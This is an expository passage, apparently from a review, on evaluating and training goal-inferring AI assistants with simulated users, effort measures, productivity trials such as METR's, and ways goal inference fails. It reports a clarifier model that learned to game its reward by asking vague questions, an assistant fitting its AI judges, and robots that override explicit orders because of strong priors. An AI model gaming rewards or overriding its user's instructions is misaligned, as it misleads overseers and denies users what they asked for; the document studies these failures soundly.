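Inflated scores would matter less if simulated users still ranked assistants correctly. Dou and colleagues tested this with nine chat assistants, from the small Phi-3 models to GPT-4o. None was a command-following baseline, so the study shows how well simulated users rank ordinary chatbots. People rated their conversations from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated those.

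The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For nine assistants without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 120,

where d is the difference between an assistant's two ranks. If two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.98.

In maths tutoring, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 for every version of the simulated user, but in document writing it was only between 0.17 and 0.47. With nine assistants, a correlation below about 0.7 isn't statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the ranking held for writing.

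The spread of people's ratings probably explains much of this difference. In maths, the assistants' average ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4. In writing, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order in people's ratings may be largely chance. Simulated users still seem to have recognised the worst writing assistants. One version's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.37 with people's ratings, but the Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93. A test with simulated users can therefore be good enough to reject a bad assistant but useless for choosing among several good ones. Experiments that compare two ways of handling an ambiguous request are often closer to choosing among good assistants.

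Dou and colleagues emphasise a correlation of at least 0.7 on both tasks, but they calculated it across 27 groups, formed by dividing each assistant's conversations by difficulty or type of document. On that measure, giving the simulator a profile of a real user raised the correlation in maths from 0.61 to 0.77. It didn't improve the ranking of the nine assistants, for which the correlation was already 0.97 without a profile. The profiles also came from the real conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so an experimenter without such conversations couldn't make them in the same way.

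### An agent that learned to ask vague questions

An assistant that trains with a simulated user can learn to exploit its habits. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, describe a clear case. They trained a small language model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of an agent in τ-bench. After each question and answer, the clarifier earned

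R = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L,

where P is the probability that the model gives to the written description of the user's true goal, and L is the length of that description in tokens (words or parts of words). A question earns a reward if the answer makes the true goal easier to predict.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking her to confirm the exchange scored −0.05, because she only repeated what she had already said. Asking how she wanted to pay scored 0.65. She gave the gift card number, which raised the model's typical probability for each token of the goal from about 3.8% to 7.3%.

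The standard simulated user is cooperative and reveals its goal gradually. In early experiments, it revealed the next part when asked a vague question such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The clarifier soon learned to repeat such questions.

Asking vague questions was a sensible way to earn the reward. Suppose each missing detail is worth 1 point, and a precise question has a 70% chance of asking about something that is still missing. The precise question earns 0.7 points on average. If a vague question always brings out a new detail, it earns 1 point, and the user works out what is missing instead of the clarifier.

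Deng and colleagues fixed the problem by training with a stricter simulated user. They instructed it to answer vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and to give details only when a question is specific and relevant. The vague question in the example now earns nothing, while the precise one still earns 0.7.

They then tested each agent with and without the clarifier, using the standard, cooperative user. Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking only 1.2 questions per task. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by an average of 5.4 points, or fewer than three of the 50 tasks. The gain is also smaller than the 9-point difference that Seshadri and colleagues found between simulated users, so testing with a second simulated user would have made the result more convincing.

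Deng and colleagues give no figures for the clarifier that learned to ask vague questions, so we don't know how much it would have harmed the results. They also didn't check whether the strict simulated user behaves more like a person. A real customer who hears "Is there anything else?" may well remember the gift card. The strict user is useful in training because it removes an easy way to earn the reward, even if it is less helpful than many people.

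### Training with role-players or with real users' messages

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether a more realistic simulated user produces a better assistant. They trained copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning. Only the simulated user differed:

- a language model with instructions to play a user with a certain goal;
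- the same role-player, but with a real person's first message;
- a role-player with a personality, such as an impatient user who wants short answers;
- a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

Two other language models judged each conversation. Unlike the assistant, they could see the user's goal. The baseline was the assistant before this training, an ordinary chat model.

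Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with each simulated user and with a new simulated user fine-tuned on conversations from a different period. They also used WildBench, in which an assistant writes the next reply in a real conversation and AI judges mark it against a checklist. Finally, 283 people worked on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants, chose the better one and continued the conversation from that reply. The table leaves out the second role-player.

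| Test | Before training | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personality role-player | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player (score out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user (score out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned user (score out of 100) | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |
| WildBench (checklist items met) | 51.1% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
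| People (win rate against the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | – | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points when tested with that role-player, but people liked it no more than the untrained assistant. An experiment that tested only with the role-player used in training would have reported a large improvement. Some of the 20 points may also come from fitting the AI judges' scoring method, which appears to be the one used in training.

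The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did better with people, winning 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained on the basic role-player. Both advantages were statistically significant but modest. People didn't try the assistant trained with the personality role-player, which came closest on WildBench. The study also didn't measure whether anyone finished sooner or needed fewer messages.

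Replacing the role-player's model with newer and larger ones did not significantly improve results on WildBench, but a larger fine-tuned user raised the share of checklist items met from 61.5% to 64.8%. Compared with the basic role-player, the fine-tuned user helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and programming depends more on solving the problem than on adapting to the user.

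CollabLLM also trained with a prompted language model playing the user, and it did help real people, though its starting model and reward differed from those in Suh and colleagues' study. Their result therefore shows only that success with a role-player may not carry over to real people.

### Simulated users that also give ratings

In these experiments, the simulated user writes messages and a separate judge scores the assistant. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) combined the two jobs in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Before each new message, their simulated user writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. For example, a user who asks for "something different" may have privately rated the reply a 2 because the assistant misunderstood the request.

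Naous and colleagues fine-tuned the simulated users on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. The messages came from real people, but the private assessments were Gemini 3.1 Pro's guesses at what each person had thought. They then compared the simulated users' ratings with real people's ratings, using the conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40 for the three sizes of fine-tuned model, and between 0.24 and 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Even at the highest correlation, the simulated ratings can't reliably predict whether a particular person was satisfied.

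The researchers then trained an assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with different simulated users and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | User's own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
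| Fine-tuned, with assessments | User's own rating | 41.4% |

Almost all the improvement came from training with any simulated user, since the best and worst were less than 2 points apart. Naous and colleagues repeated the test three times but don't report repeating the training, so the simulated users could rank differently in another training run. The fine-tuned user's more certain benefit is that training with it took less than half as much computing, because it didn't need a separate judge.

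The quality of the simulated user affected the trained assistant less here than in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Suh and colleagues' closest comparison, between the fine-tuned user and a role-player that started with a real first message, gave a difference of about 5 points on the same benchmark. Naous and colleagues used smaller models for both the user and the assistant, which may partly explain the smaller effect. No people talked to the assistants they trained, so their experiment can't show whether a difference of 1 or 2 points would matter to anyone.

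### What to check in a simulated test

An experiment is stronger if it tests the assistant with a different simulated user from the one used in training. Two simulated users made by prompting the same language model may be equally patient and polite, so a simulator built from different data is a harder test. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly tested each Minecraft assistant with eight human models, though most of those models came from the same recordings. It also helps if a different judge scores the final test.

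A study should check the simulated user separately from the assistant. If a simulated user leaks information, invents facts or stops early, the task changes, but the agent's score may not change. *UserProxyBench* (2026) therefore checks the simulated user in τ-bench. It measures whether the user follows its instructions, but a simulated user can do that perfectly without behaving like a person. For example, people who read REVOIR's finished conversations often accepted answers that its simulated user had rejected.

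Claims about real users need to be tested with people, but not on every task. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. The smaller set still has to be large enough to detect the difference in question. Estimating a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 independent comparisons, and several choices by one person in the same conversation count for less because they aren't independent. The people should also resemble the intended users. Even then, someone acting out a written goal may care less about the result than a customer with a real order.

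Finally, some of the test users should be careless. In Overcooked, people adapted to the habits of self-play agents, but a person skimming a chat may not adapt to an assistant and may pick the wrong answer to a simple question. Suppose this happens 20% of the time when an assistant asks which of two folders to delete. If both folders were equally likely at first, the assistant should be only 80% sure after the answer, which is a good reason to confirm before deleting anything. An assistant that has only dealt with attentive users may treat the answer as certain and delete the wrong folder one time in five.

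## Measuring helpfulness and user effort

Even in experiments with real users, an assistant can do well on one measure and badly on another, because each measure leaves something out.

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Share of the goal completed | How hard the user had to work |
| User actions | Time spent watching, checking and thinking |
| Time | The quality of the result, and how tiring the work was |
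| Assistant's share of the work | Whether its work saved the user any effort |
| Questions and corrections | How hard each one is to answer or make |
| Ratings | Help or harm that the user didn't notice |

### Actions, progress and undone work

Laidlaw and colleagues reported how much of the house was completed, how many actions the user took, and what share of the house the assistant built. This share can be negative, so it seems to subtract mistakes. One PPO assistant that they tried and rejected scored −14.4%, though it would have looked useful if every block it placed had counted. With this assistant, the simulated user took 206 actions and the pair completed 62.4% of the house. Alone, the same user took 200 actions and completed 70.8%.

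Another rejected assistant reduced the user's actions from 200 to 195, but the pair completed only 67.9% of the house. Dividing actions by percentage points completed shows that the work became slightly less efficient, at 2.87 actions per point instead of 2.82. The same calculation for the main comparison, with a faster simulated user, gives

alone: 245 / 90.0 = 2.72

with AssistanceZero: 179 / 92.6 = 1.93.

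This is a 29% reduction, slightly more than the 27% reduction in actions, because the pair also completed more of the house. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the assistant's building. The assistant contributed a net 26.0 of the 92.6 points, which left 66.6 for the user. At 2.72 actions per point, those would take 181 actions, close to the 179 the user took.

The ratio counts every percentage point equally, but the last parts of a house take longer to build. People building alone completed 42% of the house in 5 minutes, 80% in 10 and 95% in 20. They added 7.6 points per minute between the fifth and tenth minutes, but only 1.5 per minute over the next ten. A user who stops at 80% may therefore have a high ratio even though the house is unfinished.

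An assistant can also help people finish more of a task while requiring more effort from them. Suppose an assistant raises completion from the 90% a user reaches alone to 95%, but the user's actions rise from 245 to 300. Each of the five extra percentage points takes 11 actions, about four times the average per point when the user works alone. The extra effort may be worthwhile for someone who needs a finished house but not for someone who wanted a rough model.

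None of these figures includes the user's attention. If placing a block takes one second, an assistant that places 60 correct blocks saves the user 60 actions and a minute of clicking. But if the user checks each block for 1.5 seconds, the checking takes 90 seconds, so the job takes half a minute longer overall.

### The price of a question

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues combine quality and effort in a single score:

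effort-adjusted score = correctness − α × effort.

Effort is the number of questions and corrections in a conversation, and α is how much correctness the user would give up to avoid one of them. Suppose assistant A has a correctness of 0.80 and asks 2 questions on average, while assistant B has a correctness of 0.74 and asks 0.5.

| α | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
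| 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

A asks 1.5 more questions and gains 0.06 in correctness, so it ranks higher only when α is below 0.06 / 1.5 = 0.04. Which assistant is better depends on the user, since someone checking a medicine dose would probably want a lower α than someone asking about an old film.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore compared methods over a range of α. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR beat the other methods that can ask questions whenever α was above 0.008 if the answer was final, or above 0.002 if the user could correct it. They used each method's best setting at each α, and REVOIR had many settings, which gave it more chances to score well. The result also depends on how high α goes, because an assistant that never asks questions loses nothing as α rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this assistant scores 0.50, while one that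 asks two questions scores 0.54 before the deduction for questions. The assistant that never asks scores higher once α passes 0.04 / 2 = 0.02.

This score weights all questions equally, even though "Which film?" takes a second to answer and "What are your requirements?" may take ten minutes. Counting the words the user writes or the seconds they spend answering would distinguish such questions better.

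### Ratings and workload scales

Ratings can reveal problems that don't show up in counts, such as the loss of control that put some people off faster robot arms. But a single "helpfulness" rating may combine the quality of the result, the user's effort and how pleasant the assistant was.

Workload scales measure effort more specifically. The best known is NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also go through all 15 pairs of these items and choose which item in each pair contributed more to their workload. The number of times a person chooses an item becomes its weight in the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average.

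Averaging the six ratings can hide a rise in one kind of demand when another falls. Suppose a robot lowers physical demand from 70 to 30 but raises mental demand from 30 to 70, because the user now has to supervise it. The unweighted average doesn't change. But if the user chose mental demand in all five of its comparisons and physical demand in none, the weighted score rises by 40 × 5 / 15, or about 13 points. Researchers should therefore also report the six ratings separately.

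The scale also measures how demanding the work felt without multiplying by how long it lasted, so ten minutes rated 60 may be easier on someone than an hour rated 50. People use the numbers differently too, so a 40 from one person and a 60 from another may describe the same experience. Finally, users rate the work from memory, and they can rate their performance accurately only if they know how well they did.

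### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Users can be wrong even about whether an assistant saved them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

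The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The baseline was the same developers working without generative AI, so the trial measures the effect of having these tools. It doesn't compare goal inference with command following.

| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
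|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted large savings, of 39% and 38%.

In screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes.

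Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that using AI "felt like less effort", and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study, but another developer noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this explanation unclear. Lower effort could explain why people like a tool that slows them down, but not why they think it makes them faster.

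Measuring the amount of code would have given the opposite impression. Developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

### How the finding stands in 2026

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on code they knew well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

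METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they withheld certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds two of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to 19%. Lower pay may also have affected who took part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

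METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. The second trial's results don't overturn the separate finding of a gap between how much AI seemed to help developers and how much it measurably did.

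Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of withheld tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two AI models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot can't show how much either model helped compared with none. But a study of goal inference could use the same design, giving one group a goal-inferring assistant and the other a command-following one.

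### Faster work and more useful work

Saving time on a task matters less if the task wasn't worth doing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about both speed and value. The median worker reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, when the project hardly needed one. These figures are self-reported, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

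Another METR analysis used a language model to estimate how long seven staff members would have needed without AI for the work in 5,305 coding sessions. METR (2026) estimated that AI made this work about 1.5 to 13 times faster, but treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real benefit because people choose tasks that suit the AI and don't use it all day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets through 20 hours of work in 8, a gain of 2.5 times. Several staff members gave lower estimates than the language model did, so self-reports were the more conservative measure here.

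An AI assistant can also shift effort from its user to other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents increased coding productivity, but colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for more revisions. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, with no statistically significant increase in completed software. An experiment that measures only the programmer's effort would miss the reviewers' extra work.

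### Order effects and solo performance

Most of the user studies of robots, games and household helpers use a within-subject design, in which each person tries every condition. This removes much of the variation between fast and slow people but introduces learning effects. Suppose someone builds the same house four times and needs 10% fewer actions each time just from practice. If they need 270 actions on the first attempt, working alone, they will need about 197 on the fourth. An assistant that does nothing would therefore appear to save 27% of the actions if it were always tested last.

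A practice round removes some of this learning. Varying the order, as in the 16-person Minecraft study, spreads the rest evenly across the conditions, but one condition can still affect the next. For example, someone who watches an expert build a roof may copy the technique later, which makes the next assistant look better.

Laidlaw and colleagues divided each person's result with help by their result alone, but one unusual solo attempt can distort this ratio. Suppose an assistant makes no difference, and two people each took 100 actions with it, but one took 80 alone and the other 125. Their ratios are 1.25 and 0.8, which average 1.025, so the assistant seems to add 2.5% to the work. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this error, because the logarithms of 1.25 and 0.8 cancel exactly.

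The METR developers couldn't do the same task twice, since the second attempt would have been much easier. Becker and colleagues instead used each developer's forecast of the time without AI, F, as a measure of difficulty. They fitted

log T = a + β × AI + δ × log F + error,

where T is the actual time and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to β of about 0.17. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%, partly because the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI condition. The forecasts correct for that because developers made them before the coin flip.

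### What 10 to 20 people can show

The smallest effect a within-subject study can detect depends on how much the benefit varies from person to person. The table is based on the usual standards of a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In the last column, savings have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people.

| Participants | Detectable effect, in standard deviations of the benefit | Detectable average saving |
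|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 20 points |
| 16 | 0.75 | 15 points |
| 20 | 0.66 | 13 points |

A study of this size can detect the benefit of a very useful assistant over working alone, but it will often miss a 5-point difference between two good assistants. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't show that the two assistants are equally helpful.

Splitting people into separate groups makes detection harder. If σ is the standard deviation between people and r is the correlation between the same person's results in two conditions, the differences within people have a standard deviation of

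σ × √(2(1 − r)).

If r is 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two scores is 0.63σ. An experiment in which twenty people try both assistants can then detect an average difference of about 0.42σ, while one with two separate groups of ten can only detect a difference of about 1.32σ or more.

Giving each person more tasks also helps, but 246 tasks from 16 developers are not equivalent to one task from each of 246 developers. When Becker and colleagues allowed for the chance that other developers would have given different results, the confidence interval widened somewhat.

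Small studies are worst at finding rare failures. If an assistant makes a serious mistake with one user in ten, a study with 16 participants has about a 19% chance (0.9^16) of missing it.

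## How goal inference goes wrong

An assistant that infers goals can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still fail its user. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac describe a small building game in which a robot with certain starting beliefs builds the wrong shape no matter what the human does.

### The inference ceiling

The human and the robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. After two moves, one block stands on top of another. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block, then the robot places the fourth.

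The robot uses a common human model, in which people act as if they were alone and choose at random among equally good moves. Someone building A has only one good move, a block at the side. Someone building B has two, and so places a block at the side half the time. If b is the robot's starting belief in A, a block at the side changes it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is a ceiling. If the model also allows for mistakes, the same move is weaker evidence and the belief rises less.

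With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33. The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot assigns B a probability of 1 and completes it with a block at the side. A human who wants A gets B either way. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, because the ceiling is then below 0.5. A second move of the same kind would raise the robot's belief in A from 0.33 to 0.5, but by then the shape is finished.

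More generally, suppose goal A has k best moves and goal B has m, including all of A's. Seeing one of A's best moves multiplies the odds of A over B by at most m/k. If the two goals have the same best moves, seeing one doesn't help the robot tell which goal is correct.

### Reading moves as signals

Lazarski and Fisac remove the ceiling by having the robot assume that the human chooses moves with the robot's interpretation in mind. With b = 0.2 and one of the paper's settings for how reliably the robot picks its best move, the reasoning goes as follows:

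1. A robot that takes moves at face value has a belief in A of 0.33 after a block at the side and 0 after a block on top.
2. If that robot sometimes picks the worse move, it places its own block at the side 34% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.
3. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. A human who wants A therefore expects 0.68 points from a block at the side and −0.24 from one on top. A human who wants B expects 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top.
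4. A human who has worked this out places a block at the side for A and on top for B. The signal-reading robot knows this, so a block at the side raises its belief in A to 1.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if each goal has signals that no other goal shares and sending a signal has no downside for the human. A single move therefore can't identify the goal if there are more goals than distinguishable moves, as in the Minecraft house-building study.

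The proof also assumes a human who always picks the best move. In the example, if the human's reliability K is 1, the paper's formulas give a belief in A of about 0.31 after a block at the side, which is below the face-value ceiling. At K = 5 the belief is about 0.71. The paper's tests are calculations like these for different starting beliefs and levels of reliability, and no people played the game.

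This example also has an easier solution that requires no inference. Both shapes need at least one more block at the side, so a robot could always put its block there and let the human choose the shape with the other block. It would do as well as the signal-reading robot.

### When the human isn't signalling

Signal-reading can backfire if people don't choose their moves as signals. Someone who wants B and happens to start with the block at the side will get the wrong shape from the signal-reading robot. The table gives the average score out of 2 in the block game if 20% of people want A and the robots always take their best move.

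| Human | Face-value robot | Signal-reading robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Signals | 1.6 | 2.0 |

In this game, signal-reading is better only if more than half of people signal.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that one part of this pattern holds in every game with a shared reward. Pairing a signal-reading robot with a human who isn't signalling never does better than pairing a face-value robot with a human who is signalling. First, the face-value robot is the best response to a human who isn't signalling, so replacing it with a signal-reading robot can't improve the result. Second, the signalling human adapts to the face-value robot, and so does at least as well with it as a human who doesn't adapt.

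Milli and Dragan compare a "literal" robot with a "pedagogic" one, but both infer the human's goal, so neither is a command-following baseline. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching it and would have crossed the grass to show that this was allowed, so it concludes that the grass is forbidden. But the person may have had no preference between the grass and the pavement. The literal robot takes the person's choice at face value, and if it starts out 50% sure that the grass is forbidden, it becomes only about 67% sure.

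They then tested both robots on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour could be safe or deduct points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to theirs. The robots had to guess the rules from the recorded moves.

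As the theory predicts, the signal-reading robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the face-value robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the signal-reading robot was also slightly less accurate than the face-value robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. One reason is that only 70% of these people fitted the teaching model better than the model of someone acting alone. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the signal-reading robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still higher than the face-value robot's, so real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

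A model that combined both kinds of behaviour predicted people's moves much better but didn't help the robot infer the rules. A model of human behaviour can get better at predicting moves that already make the goal obvious while getting worse at telling goals apart when a move is ambiguous. Testing such a model only on how well it predicts actions can therefore be misleading.

*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* gives evidence in favor of goal inference. In the 2023 study, 30 people used example strings to communicate a text pattern to a program. If someone gives "0000" and "0010", both "ends in 0" and "any string" fit, but someone who meant "any string" would probably have included an example ending in 1. The program that takes into account which examples a person would choose therefore picks "ends in 0". The baseline was close to a literal follower,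 since it picked at random among all the patterns that fitted the examples.

When participants could give only strings that matched the pattern, they completed 95% of tasks with the signal-reading program and about half with the baseline. They completed nearly every task with both when they could also give strings that didn't match. Unlike the people in Milli and Dragan's recordings, participants saw the program's guess after each example and could adjust, which may have helped them learn which examples worked as signals.

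Lazarski and Fisac respond to the criticism of signal-reading robots by arguing that these robots react more to what people do, and so give people more control over the result, even if the robots' model of the human is inexact. In the block game, a person who understands the signals can get either shape from the signal-reading robot but only B from the face-value robot. But Milli and Dragan measured how accurately robots interpret people as they actually behave, and more control doesn't guarantee better results for someone who doesn't know the signals. To test the reply, researchers would need to have people play the game several times and see whether they learn to use that control.

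### Five causes of failure

Failures of goal inference have five main causes, and a literal follower avoids most of them at the price of different errors.

| Cause | Would a literal follower avoid the error? | What it would get wrong instead |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence fits several goals | Only if the instruction is complete | It may choose the wrong option that fits the words |
| The prior is too strong | Yes | It carries out orders given by mistake |
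| The model of the person is wrong | Yes | It repeats the person's errors of judgement |
| The true goal is missing | Yes, if the person can state it | It leaves the person to specify every step |
| The assistant is too cautious | Yes | It acts when it should have checked |

In the block game, a literal follower could complete A if told to "put your block at the side". But "help me finish" would leave it with the same two options as the face-value robot and no reason to prefer either. The literal followers in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles had this problem when a user asked for "the red key" and there were three red keys.

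*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that infers what the human wants from all the orders so far. The obedient robot is a true command-following baseline, but the robots and the human were simulated. The paper proves that if the robot's model is correct and the human sometimes gives poor orders, the best inferring robot gets more reward on average than the obedient one. If the human never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys.

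A strong prior can make an inferring robot ignore a perfectly good order. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that its owner wants coffee, and the owner asks for tea. If the robot's model says that people name the wrong drink 10% of the time, its belief in coffee is still

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68,

so it brings coffee. If the robot had started at 50%, its belief in tea would now be 90%. A literal follower brings tea in either case, which is wrong if the owner misspoke.

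Milli and colleagues suggest ignoring the prior and choosing the goal that makes the orders most likely. A robot that does this follows the first order as long as some possible goal would make that order the best one. It also acts the same way even if it misjudges how reliable the human's orders are, whereas the theoretically best robot may not. But it can't correct for a person who makes the same mistake consistently, because its model treats mistakes as random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned that an assistant can also misinterpret the situation by treating its own inaction as evidence about the user.

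### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule compares the goals on a list with each other, so it can't show that they are all wrong. Suppose a user's movements have a probability of 0.0001 under one known goal and 0.000001 under another. Both explanations are poor, but after rescaling, the robot assigns the first a probability of 99%.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, tested a robot that also checks how well its best explanation fits. It calculates

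confidence = t × k / (2 × extra cost),

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of separate movements the robot can control. The extra cost is how much worse the user's route is than the best route to the predicted goal. The user keeps all the control if confidence is 1 or less, and a share of 1/confidence if it is higher. For an arm with seven joints, after 10 steps, an extra cost of 10 gives a confidence of 3.5 and leaves the user with 29% of the control. An extra cost of 70 gives a confidence of 0.5, so the robot doesn't help.

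Eleven people steered a simulated robot arm with a keyboard using this method, policy blending, and direct teleoperation, which was the command-following baseline. When the target was on the robot's list, the new method did about as well as blending and required much less effort than direct teleoperation. When the target was missing from the list, or the user wanted to pour from a cup and the robot's model didn't include pouring, blending took more effort and users followed the intended path less closely. The new method performed almost the same as direct teleoperation in these cases because it returned control to the user.

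In the pouring task, blending sometimes forced people towards the wrong goal, so they couldn't pour. Its movements still scored well for efficiency because the robot went smoothly to the wrong place. Users rated all three methods poorly on tasks the robot hadn't yet learned. Giving back control avoids harm but doesn't help the user with the task. After five demonstrations of each new task, the confidence-aware robot could help with it, and users needed less effort than with direct teleoperation.

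An assistant's model can also leave out something the person cares about, rather than a whole goal. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that carries a cup and tracks the cup's height above the table but not its distance from the person. When someone pushes the arm away from their body, the cup also gets a little closer to the table, so the robot infers that it should carry cups lower. The proposed remedy compares the push with the smallest one that would have lowered the cup by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they probably wanted something else, and the robot learns less from the push.

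In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this significantly reduced unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour compared with a baseline that learned from every push. There was no significant loss when people corrected something its model included. A literal follower would yield to the push and then return to its original path. It wouldn't learn anything wrong from the push, but the person might have to push it again next time.

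Milli and colleagues found in their simulations that a robot can do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out some of the features the human cares about, whereas extra, irrelevant features do no lasting harm. They therefore had the robot obey the first ten orders and check how often it would have chosen the same action from its own inferences. If its choices often differed from the orders, the robot kept obeying. This improved its results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when no features were missing.

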